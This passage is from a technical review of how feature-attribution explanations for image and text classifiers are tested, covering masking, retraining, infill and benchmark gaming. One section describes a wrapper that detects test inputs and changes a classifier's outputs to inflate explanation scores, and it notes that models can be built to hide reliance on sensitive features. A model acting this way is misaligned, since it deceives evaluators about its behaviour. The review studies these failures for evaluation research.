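Hase and colleagues also measured how much different replacements disrupt text models. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five different ways. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the MASK token or blocked the network's attention to them. Setting embeddings to zero, the reference that Sundararajan and colleagues use for text, gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than MASK did.

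The fifth option averaged the model's predictions over substitute words proposed by a language model. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, although it produces the most natural text. Unfamiliarity may not fully explain this gap, because a plausible substitute can also change the meaning. Replacing "dull" with "brilliant" in a film review, for example, reads naturally but reverses the verdict. Accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how unfamiliar an altered input is.

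### Crosswords and mazes

Convolutional image networks such as ResNet50 are particularly sensitive to blacked-out patches. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet50 classified the result as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The pattern of black squares itself affected the classification, an effect they call missingness bias.

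They repeated the experiment on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels. When a quarter of each picture was black, most of the network's changed predictions had little to do with the original class. When half was black, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. The results were much the same with other colours and other convolutional networks. Blurring the patches caused less bias, but the class was still roughly recognisable in a completely blurred picture, so the blur had not removed the information.

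Missingness bias can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues removed the patches that LIME ranked highest in explaining ResNet50's predictions. They repeated the test with rankings made for another copy of ResNet50, rankings made for a vision transformer, and random rankings. ResNet50's predictions changed at about the same rate in all four cases, so the test could not distinguish an explanation of this network from a random ranking.

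The bias can even make a random ranking score better than a saliency ranking. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that blacking out random patches lowered ResNet50's accuracy faster than blacking out the most salient patches first. They attribute this to scattered black squares looking like a maze, whereas the salient patches tend to lie together and leave one large hole.

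Vision transformers are affected much less. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, attaches a position to each one and passes them through attention layers, which accept any number of patches. The tester can therefore leave patches out instead of choosing a colour to cover them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the network usually kept its prediction or changed it to a related class. The test with four sets of explanations also worked as it should. The network's own explanations changed its predictions fastest, followed by those for another copy of the same network, while the ResNet50 and random ones had little effect.

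That comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested the vision transformer with blacked-out pixels. It was still far less biased than ResNet50, so much of the benefit comes from the network itself, though leaving patches out worked better. The choice of replacement still matters, since Picard and colleagues found unstable deletion rankings on a vision transformer when they replaced pixels. Leaving patches out avoids that choice but assumes that a network trained on complete pictures responds sensibly to incomplete ones.

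Balasubramanian and Feizi propose a similar method for convolutional networks, called layer masking, which tracks the missing region through the network. Before each layer, it fills a thin border just inside the region with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the layer does not detect an artificial edge, and it discards the values deeper inside. With half the patches missing at random, ResNet50 kept an accuracy of over 70%. Layer masking needs no retraining and can remove single pixels, but it requires access to every layer, and vision transformers remained more robust.

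### Training the model on masked inputs

If masked inputs are a problem because they are unfamiliar to the model, one remedy is to train the model on them. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements nearly disappeared. After Jain and colleagues trained ResNet50 with half the image patches missing, the test could be used to distinguish the four sets of LIME explanations.

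The training also changed how attribution methods compared. These are the sufficiency values, in percentage points (lower is better), for BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The Anchors method looks for a small set of words that nearly always keeps the prediction the same.

| Method | Ordinary training | Training on masked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
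| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors leads by 8 points on the ordinary models but trails LIME by 4 on the others. Comprehensiveness changed too, and for LIME it fell on all five datasets in the main comparison, for example from 52.0 to 36.3 points on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made high values easier to get, because they make it easier to find a set of words whose removal sends the probability to an extreme. They warn against preferring ordinary models on the grounds that their explanations get better values.

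These figures come from different models, though, so some of the change may reflect a real difference between them. A model trained to predict the label from a few remaining words will learn to use whatever information they contain. The lending model described earlier used only the job column and ignored a second column that always matched it. If its training hides the job column half the time, the model will learn to read the copy instead. Hiding the job column then no longer lowers the score, and a model that relied on one feature now behaves like OR. Training with hidden features has changed the behaviour that the test was supposed to measure. This doesn't matter much if the developer deploys the new model and wants an explanation of that one, but it gives no reason to trust the results for a model already in use.

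*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives two conditions for faithfulness, which it calls "agreement" (accurate predictions of stated changes) and "validity" (training that covered those changes). Its model, Steerling-8B, was trained on masked text from the start. It learned to write by restoring tokens hidden behind MASK, with the hidden share of each block of text varying from none to all. The model therefore learned to treat MASK as "no information here", so replacing a token with MASK meets the validity condition.

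For its attributions, however, Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients with MASK as the reference input. The method moves each token's embedding in small steps from MASK to the real token. The work describes this path as one through states that the model was trained on, but only the two ends fit that description, because each token in training was either hidden or visible, never partway between. By the work's own definition, validity holds for replacing whole tokens but doesn't clearly hold for the blends where Integrated Gradients computes its gradients. Validity also doesn't establish agreement, and the four interpretability metrics that the work tracks as models grow all concern internal concepts instead of input attributions.

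### A blank picture for each network

People choose black or grey because it looks empty to them, but it may not be empty to the network. Picard and colleagues therefore search for a picture that the particular network treats as empty. They fix how much of each spatial frequency the picture contains, using the average for real photographs, and adjust only how the frequencies line up (their phases φ). The search minimises

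‖h(picture with phases φ)‖²

where h is the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer. If the search reached zero, the logits would be the final layer's constant terms, with nothing added by the picture. The resulting pictures differed widely across nine networks. On ResNet50, this replacement gave a better trade-off than the others between removing information and staying close to the training data.

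The search needs the network's weights and may miss the best answer. More seriously, it tests only a completely blank picture. During a deletion test, the picture is part photograph and part blank, and the search doesn't ensure that a blank patch contributes nothing when half a dog is still visible beside it. Treating zero as "no information" is also a strong assumption, since the constant terms may themselves favour some classes. And a better trade-off doesn't mean that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

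### Filling the gap with a generated picture

Generative models can now fill a hole in a photograph realistically, which seems to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, FUD, that uses diffusion models to reconstruct the removed regions so that they fit the rest of the picture. A diffusion model generates a picture by gradually turning noise into something that resembles its training images. Zhu, Jin and colleagues report that FUD's results differ significantly from those of earlier tests and are more reliable.

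A good reconstruction may put back what the test removed. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first. When the deletion test removes some of the snow, the diffusion model fills the gap with more snow, because the rest of the image shows a husky surrounded by it. The score hardly changes, so the faithful attribution gets a poor result. If an unfaithful attribution leads the test to remove the dog instead, the diffusion model may well fill that gap with snow too, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses. In another of their examples, a random ranking and a structured one led to reconstructions with the same content, and so to identical deletion scores. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise the same concern about a dog's snout, which a generator may redraw because a snout is the most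 likely thing to be there.

Infill is a sensible way to measure what a feature adds to its surroundings. Averaging the model's output over many generated fillings of the same gap approximates the value that Lundberg and Lee assign to the remaining features. Under this definition, a patch of snow gets little credit if the rest of the picture already implies it, so infill is a poor guide for a developer who wants to know whether the classifier relies on snow.

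Infill also assumes that the generator produces good replacements. If its training data included few huskies indoors, it will rarely generate one, and the test result will depend on that data as well as on the classifier's training data. Tests with two different generators could rank the same attribution methods differently, and the tester would have no simple way to tell which ranking was right.

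### Adversarial replacement

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, replace a removed feature with its value in an adversarial example, a copy of the input altered slightly, using the model's gradients, so that the model gets it wrong. They make this copy by altering the whole input in ten gradient steps, enough to bring the model's accuracy down to chance. They replace features once from the most to the least important and once in the opposite order, then compare the two accuracy curves.

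Their image results include a striking failure when zeros replace the removed features. Each number below is the average fall in accuracy when the highest-ranked features are removed first, divided by the fall when all features are removed. Higher is better, and each number is averaged over three datasets and three convolutional networks.

| Ranking | Adversarial | Interpolation from neighbours | Zeros |
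|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.724 | 0.800 | 0.762 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.672 | 0.702 | 0.843 |
| Random | 0.527 | 0.535 | 0.763 |

When removed pixels are set to zero, a random ranking does as well as Grad-CAM, as one would expect if scattered black pixels disrupt the network more than one black region. With either of the other replacements, Grad-CAM does far better than the random ranking.

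The gap between the two removal orders should be zero for a random ranking, so Hsieh and colleagues measure it to check for bias. On images, the gap was −0.001 with zeros and 0.000 with the adversarial method. Zeros pass this check despite the failure in the table because the reverse of a random ranking is also random, so the damage cancels. The check revealed more on recordings of brain activity, where the gap was 0.126 with zeros and 0.003 with adversarial values when the features were windows of time.

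Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two removal orders ranked the attribution methods similarly. Adversarial replacement gave the best agreement in 30 of 48 combinations of data and model. But on ImageNet, interpolation did better on all three networks, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for adversarial replacement. Replacing features with zeros gave negative correlations, so methods that ranked high in one removal order tended to rank low in the other. They acknowledge that agreement alone proves little, because a replacement that leaves information behind can also produce it.

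The larger assumption is that misleading a model about a feature is equivalent to removing the feature. The two differ in the linear example, where an adversary that can move each feature by at most ε can lower the output by at most 2ε through x₁ and ε through x₂, whatever values the features have. In general the largest fall is ε·|w_i|, so on linear models this test favours the absolute value of the gradient, just as replacing features with zeros favours gradient times input. The results for audio fit this calculation. When the features were parts of a spectrogram (a picture of a sound's frequencies over time), the gap between the two orders was 0.427 for the absolute gradient and 0.003 for the signed gradient. Adversarial replacement is best seen as a test of which features can most easily mislead a model, and these may be quite different from the features it relied on.

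### Combining both removal orders

A cheaper proposal keeps the ordinary replacements and subtracts one result from the other. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed this in 2024 under the name Symmetric Relevance Gain. As Picard and colleagues describe it, the measure is

SRG = insertion area − deletion area

Møller and colleagues use essentially the same difference. The subtraction works if the damage from the replacement depends only on how many features are missing. If blacking out any 50 patches lowers the model's score by 0.2, both curves drop by 0.2 at that point and the loss cancels. The loss does not cancel if 50 scattered patches do more damage than 50 adjacent ones, as happened with the maze-like patterns.

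Subtraction doesn't help in the linear example either. The two areas have a fixed sum, so their difference ranks methods exactly as deletion alone does. When zeros replace the removed features, SRG is 0.5 for gradient times input and −0.5 for the gradient. When averages replace them, SRG is −0.75 for gradient times input and 0.75 for the gradient.

Blücher and colleagues found that their measure ranked methods fairly consistently. Picard and colleagues tested it with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods on ResNet50, and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the disagreement to the replacements used in the earlier work, which stayed close to the training data but removed little information. Their account may be unfair to the original work, since they are critics of the measure, but audio results from Hsieh and colleagues also suggest that this kind of measure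 depends on the replacement. Hsieh and colleagues measure the gap between removal orders, which is likewise a difference between two curves. For spectrograms, the signed gradient had the largest gap under interpolation, 0.657. Under adversarial replacement, its gap was 0.003, barely above the 0.001 for a random ranking.

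## Does retraining the model on altered inputs repair the test?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It trains a new classifier on pictures with the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest removed, instead of pictures with random masks. The new classifier has seen such holes in training, but it is not the classifier being explained, and it can learn to predict the class from the shape of the holes.

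### Remove and retrain

ROAR has five steps.

1. Train a classifier, and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
5. Repeat the training several times, because it is partly random, and repeat the whole procedure for other shares.

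Lower accuracy is better, because it means the method found the pixels that carried the information.

Hooker and colleagues had good evidence that deleting pixels without retraining exaggerates how much information is lost. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of the original ResNet50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on such pictures reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

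They then tested 18 attribution methods and variants on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every share of removed pixels, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad also did worse than random. The only two kinds of averaging that clearly beat the random ranking were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

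Negative attributions may account for some of the poor results. When pixels are removed in order from highest to lowest attribution, the most negative ones go last. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that when these pixels lie on the object, leaving them in the image gives the new classifier information about it. Squaring the attributions moves these pixels to the top of the ranking, which would help explain why squaring alone lifted all three basic methods slightly above random.

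The test takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five shares with three repeats, which takes 120 training runs, and had to use the small images of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. Sarpong and Commey note that the computation required has kept ROAR to small experiments, but they still count it among the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs.

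### A verdict on a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier too. This seems right. If the original had ignored those pixels, the new classifier could have learned the same weights and done equally well.

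Even if accuracy doesn't fall, the attribution may still be correct. The lending model ignores a copy of its job column, so a correct attribution ranks the job column first. But once ROAR removes that column, the retrained model uses the copy and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend removing many different shares of the inputs, because accuracy will drop once the last copy is gone. For models that explicitly select their features, they also advise removing the ignored inputs before retraining. That would work here, but only because we already know which column the model ignores.

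Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a similar difficulty. Each example has 16 features that share the same random noise, and four of them also contain a much weaker signal that determines the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 features without the signal first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 had been removed, which they consider the correct result.

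The result is correct about the data, but probably not about the original model. A linear model fitted to all 16 features uses the 12 signal-free ones to subtract the shared noise from the other four, so it relies on them, and deleting them makes its predictions worse. The retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel the noise using the four remaining features alone. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. ROAR also gives only one result per method for the whole dataset, so it can't check the explanation of a single prediction.

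### The shape of the hole

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe another problem with retraining, which they call class information leakage. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with a blank patch. The retrained classifier can then classify every picture correctly from the position of the patch. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good attribution a poor score.

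Rong and colleagues analyse the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x̃ the altered picture. Then

I(x̃; C) = I(C; x̃ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x̃)

The left side is how much the altered picture reveals about the class. It stands for the test's outcome, since a retrained classifier is usually more accurate when it has more information. The feature information, I(C; x̃ | M), is what the picture reveals to someone who already knows the mask, and it is the quantity the test should measure. The mask information, I(C; M), is what the mask reveals by itself. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered picture. It is large when the mask is hard to infer from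 the picture.

In the left-or-right example, suppose that both sides are equally likely, that the background is uninformative and that the attribution covers the object exactly. In bits, the terms are:

| Replacement | Test outcome | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colour found nowhere else | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An infill that nobody can detect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

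The feature information is zero in both rows, as it should be, because the object has been removed. But when the hole is visible, the test outcome is one bit, all of which comes from the mask.

The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. Another network could identify the pixels replaced by a constant colour almost without error, so the mitigator was close to zero. A ROAR result on such data may therefore depend mostly on the pattern of removed pixels.

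### Hiding the hole

To fix this, they make the missing pixels harder to detect. They set each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four that share a side with it by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. They then add a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the exact averages.

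With this infill, retraining made little difference to how eight attribution methods ranked. The rank correlation between the results with and without retraining was 0.84 for removing the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 for removing the least relevant first. Filling the pixels with a constant colour instead gave correlations of 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining and call the test RemOve And Debias, or ROAD. It took 33 seconds per method on hardware where ROAR took 65 minutes. ROAD also tests the original model, which removes the objection that ROAR tests a different one.

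The two removal orders also agree better with the new infill. With a constant-colour infill and retraining, their rankings of the methods had a correlation of −0.01, and SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients ranked last of four in one order and first in the other. With the new infill, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without.

This is an improvement, though the eight methods were all versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. The infill may also produce some of the agreement by restoring what the test removed. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the neighbours of an isolated missing pixel often nearly recovers it. The infill can't do the same for a large hole, so ROAD may penalise methods that scatter their highest attributions.

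Vision transformers may have little need for either remedy. When Jain and colleagues trained one with half its patches left out, it responded to missing patches much as it had before.

### Smoother maps, better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, took finished attribution maps and blurred them, using either a Gaussian filter or a filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby. The filters had no access to the model or the picture. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, such a step cannot add information about the model. Yet it usually improved the scores. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels, these are the numbers of comparisons in which the blurred map did better:

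| Test | Largest nearby value | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found an example. Smoothing the maps from its own method raised their ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM, whose maps are naturally smooth.

The theorem alone doesn't show that these better scores are undeserved. Blurring a grainy photograph adds no information about the scene, but it can bring the pixels closer to their true values, and blurring a noisy attribution might do the same. A comparison of two random rankings is stronger evidence against the test. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph, either as scattered pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels removed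 and 28% with a rectangle removed. Neither choice depends on the model, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of what they removed.

This casts doubt on the original comparison with a random ranking, whose pixels were scattered. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely spread pixels. A fairer control would be a random map about as smooth as the attribution. Song and colleagues recommend at least reporting how smooth each method's maps are, since a simple measure of smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

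They also prove that a map with no information about the model can get a better result than a faithful one. Suppose the label always equals x₁ and is unrelated to x₂, but a badly trained model relies on x₂. A faithful attribution ranks x₂ first. ROAR removes x₂, and the new model still predicts perfectly from x₁, so the attribution gets the worst possible result. A method that ranks x₁ first for every model would get the best possible result.

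### Moving the picture instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting whole pixels. If any one of several pixels is enough to identify the class, accuracy won't fall until all of them are gone, so the test can't show whether a method ranked them correctly. They demonstrated this on artificial data with 64 features, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other. When they mixed increasing amounts of noise into correct attributions, ROAR and ROAD gave the same results at every noise level.

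GOAR subtracts from the whole input x a vector v that has the attribution's direction and a chosen length. Some of this movement leaves visible traces that a new classifier could learn, so GOAR adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model to restore a realistic picture. It then retrains the classifier and counts the examples misclassified at any distance up to the current one. On the artificial data, GOAR correctly favoured the less noisy attributions. On tabular data about adults, its results correlated at 0.97 with how well the attributions matched the known important features, compared with −0.75 for ROAR.

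This success is partly due to the design of the test. Moving the input against v suits gradients better than Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, which are not meant as directions. The known features came from simple models such as logistic regression, whose gradient is proportional to its coefficients. Unsurprisingly, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best in GOAR on every kind of data. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the goal is to rank individual pixels. GOAR also depends on the quality of the diffusion model, and running it requires computation on top of retraining.

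### One evaluator for every method

The leak arises because the new classifier trains on masks that the attribution method chose. EVAL-X, from Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, avoids this by training a separate evaluator q on random masks r, which keep each feature with a probability of one half. The training maximises

the average of log q(y | x masked by r)

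where y is the correct label. The masks have no relation to the label, so the evaluator can't learn to read them. The tester then shows it only the features in a rationale and measures how well it predicts the label. Ideally, the evaluator learns the probability of each label given the values of those features and nothing else. One evaluator can test any number of methods.

Jethani and colleagues used EVAL-X to reveal a flaw in L2X, a method that trains one network to choose pixels and another to predict the label from them. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while choosing a single pixel per image, because the first network had classified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. EVAL-X's accuracy on the same pixels was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

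An evaluator trained on images with about half the pixels removed at random will almost never see an image with only one pixel left, so very small rationales are unfamiliar to it. Jethani and colleagues partly eased this concern by finding that EVAL-X gave results similar to those of models trained separately on each subset of features. An explanation can also still be designed to get a high score, as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found.

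EVAL-X reveals little about the original model because it measures how well the chosen features predict the correct label. Training the evaluator on the original model's predictions instead would make it measure how well a rationale predicts the model's output, but it still couldn't identify the features the model uses. For the lending model, the copy of the job column that the model ignores predicts every decision, so a rationale containing only that copy would get a perfect score.

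Fine-tuning the original model, which means continuing its training from its existing weights, keeps it closer to the original than retraining from scratch. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a classifier once on randomly masked inputs, then removes random samples of the highest-ranked features, never removing more than was masked in fine-tuning. The paper checks this test by adding increasing noise to Grad-CAM maps, on the assumption that noisier maps are worse. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, with the most important pixels removed first, F-Fidelity ranked the maps roughly in the expected order, while ROAR almost exactly reversed it. Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to leakage. Noise disguises the shape of the removed region, and here that apparently mattered more than ROAR's bias toward smooth maps.

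*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on masked text and then explains the fine-tuned model itself. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, so a developer would probably lose little by deploying the fine-tuned model.

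## Can a method score well without explaining better?

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues raised the comprehensiveness score of a text classifier's rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the rationales or the classifier's predictions. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Several research groups nevertheless design attribution methods to maximize deletion and insertion scores, and they have a reasonable argument for doing so.

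### A classifier that detects the test

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency compare the model's outputs for the whole text, the rationale alone, and the text without the rationale. These three inputs are easy to tell apart, since a tenth of the tokens in a film review doesn't read like a review. Hsia and colleagues trained a second network, the case detector, to distinguish them and to identify the class that the rationale supports. They then combined it with the original classifier in a wrapper that follows three rules.

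1. If the input is a whole text, return the original classifier's output.
2. If the input is a rationale for class y, return a probability of 1 for y.
3. If the input is the remainder after removing a rationale for y, return 0 for y and 1 for some other class.

These are the comprehensiveness values for film reviews and for yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ):

| Rationale from | Reviews, original | Reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
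|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random highlights | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Sufficiency improved much less, by 0.05 on average for the reviews. The original classifier already gave the predicted class an average probability of 85.8% from the rationale alone, which left little room for improvement. But it still gave that class 77.7% without the rationale, because a long review contains plenty of other evidence. The wrapper cut the probability without the rationale to 1.6%.

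With the wrapper, random highlights scored better than any real method did without it. The random rows are identical for the two datasets, which may be a copying error, but the result was similar on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. There the wrapper raised the score of random highlights from 0.04 to 0.91, while no real method exceeded 0.15 without it. The wrapper was slightly less well disguised on FEVER because the detector sometimes mistook a whole text for a fragment, which lowered the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 90.7 to 90.0.

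The high values are correct in the sense that the wrapped model does abandon its prediction when someone removes the rationale. But it does this only on fragments that nobody submits outside a test, so the values are no evidence of how it classifies whole reviews. The trick also requires control of the model, so it is a much greater threat when developers compare models they built themselves than when a researcher compares attribution methods on a model that someone else trained. Developers can also build models that mislead the attribution methods, for example by hiding a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

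### Rationales that encode the prediction

EVAL-X, the separate evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, was meant to detect rationales that merely encode the predicted class. Hsia and colleagues found two ways to evade it, using film reviews and a classifier with 92.5% accuracy. They counted a rationale as detected if the evaluator's accuracy on it was more than 10% below the classifier's.

The first way uses only the predicted class and word counts from the training data. If the prediction is "positive", it picks the words in the review that are most disproportionately common in positive reviews. With one word, the evaluator's accuracy was only 61.5%, so it failed EVAL-X. Accuracy was 83.7% with 10 words, which is enough to pass, and 92.4% with 100 words.

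The second way to score well is to query the evaluator. Someone with access to its weights can search the review for a single word that makes it output the predicted class, and the evaluator's accuracy then matches the classifier's exactly. Someone without access can train a few imitations of the evaluator and combine their votes. Rationales of 50 words chosen by four imitations reached 83.0% accuracy.

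Words typical of positive reviews are real evidence for the label "positive", and EVAL-X is right to rate them highly in that sense. But the method chose them using nothing from the classifier except its final answer. Two classifiers that agree on a review would therefore get the same rationale even if one relied on the adjectives and the other on the director's name.

### Searching for the best score

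Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone uses LIME or Integrated Gradients if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation. One could instead search directly for the ranking that scores best on them. Some tests already have a known best method. For example, if the test is whether removing the top-ranked word changes the prediction, no method can beat occlusion, which tries removing each word.

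Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need a longer search, because a sentence of 19 words has more than 10¹⁷ possible rankings. Zhou and Shah used beam search, which builds rankings one word at a time from the top and keeps the 100 best at each step. They tested it on a model that judges the sentiment of sentences, and averaged both measures over every rationale length. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for a random ranking. Its sufficiency was 0.020, compared with 0.033 for LIME (lower is better).

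Zhou and Shah also looked for signs that the search had exploited the test. Its rankings did well on average on several other measures, were competitive on tests with known answers, and gave no strong evidence of exploiting the model. They therefore recommend the search. But they also point out that one can make any method win by designing a test that scores each attribution on its distance from that method's output. How much a first place means therefore depends on the reasons for choosing the test.

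Hase and colleagues searched for the best set of words at each length instead of ranking the words, so their method can choose "enjoyable" as the best single word and "must see" as the best pair. Their Parallel Local Search starts from ten random sets and repeatedly tries small changes, keeping those that improve the result. They allowed every method the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. Even random search, which draws sets at random and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, and only Parallel Local Search consistently beat random search. On BoolQ, Parallel Local Search reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points, compared with 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME.

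In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for the best order in which to remove them. They prove that finding the exact best order is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large inputs. Their method, TRACE, instead swaps pairs of patches thousands of times, usually keeping the swaps that help. In a check with 16 patches, it came very close to an upper limit on the score of any ranking.

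With each of three replacements, TRACE scored about twice as high on ResNet-18 as Grad-CAM, the best of eight existing methods on that network. However, Wang and Wang seem to have used the same replacement for searching and scoring. The maps also became noisier with smaller patches, which they take as a sign that the search was disrupting the network with unfamiliar inputs. They recommend removing large patches instead of pixels. They also note that every test has some explanation that maximises its score, and question whether that explanation is the desired one.

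### Training a network to produce the map

Searching separately for each input is slow, so two groups train a network to produce good maps directly. Training needs gradients, but a ranking has none. A small change in an attribution usually leaves the order the same, but occasionally makes two features swap places.

Møller and colleagues get around this with a method called Ra-NEM. The insertion area is the average score over all the numbers k of features one could keep. Ra-NEM estimates it by drawing k at random, keeping the k features with the highest attributions and replacing the rest. For an attribution a, training minimises

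ℓ = −f(x with all features outside top_k(a + g) replaced)

where g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Adding this noise and taking the k largest values is equivalent to drawing k features one after another, without repeats, with probabilities proportional to e^(a_i). The noise makes the selection try different sets. When computing gradients, the method also replaces the sharp cut-off at rank k with a smooth curve, so that the gradients show which attributions to raise.

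The network that produces the map takes the classifier's internal representations as input, and the classifier never changes. Møller and colleagues trained this network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with six values of k per photograph and a replacement chosen at random from zeros, blur and noise. Once trained, it produced a map in about 0.004 seconds, compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE.

They measured the insertion area, with blur as the replacement, minus the deletion area, with zeros:

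| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

NEMt is an earlier method of the same family. Ra-NEM came first on three networks, but its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over Integrated Gradients on the vision transformer did not reach the significance level that its other leads did. On VGG16 it came fifth of nine. Møller and colleagues think it ranked lower there because Ra-NEM predicts a map from its training without checking it against the classifier's output for the new photograph, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

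Ra-NEM also did well on other measures. On ResNet50, setting its top 16.8% of pixels to zero was enough on average to change the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. This isn't independent evidence, since zeros were among the pixel replacements used to train Ra-NEM. Adding slight noise to the photograph changed its maps less than any other method's. Randomising the classifier's weights changed them almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.051 between the old and new maps. But randomisation also scrambles the representations that Ra-NEM uses, so its maps would probably change whether or not they were faithful.

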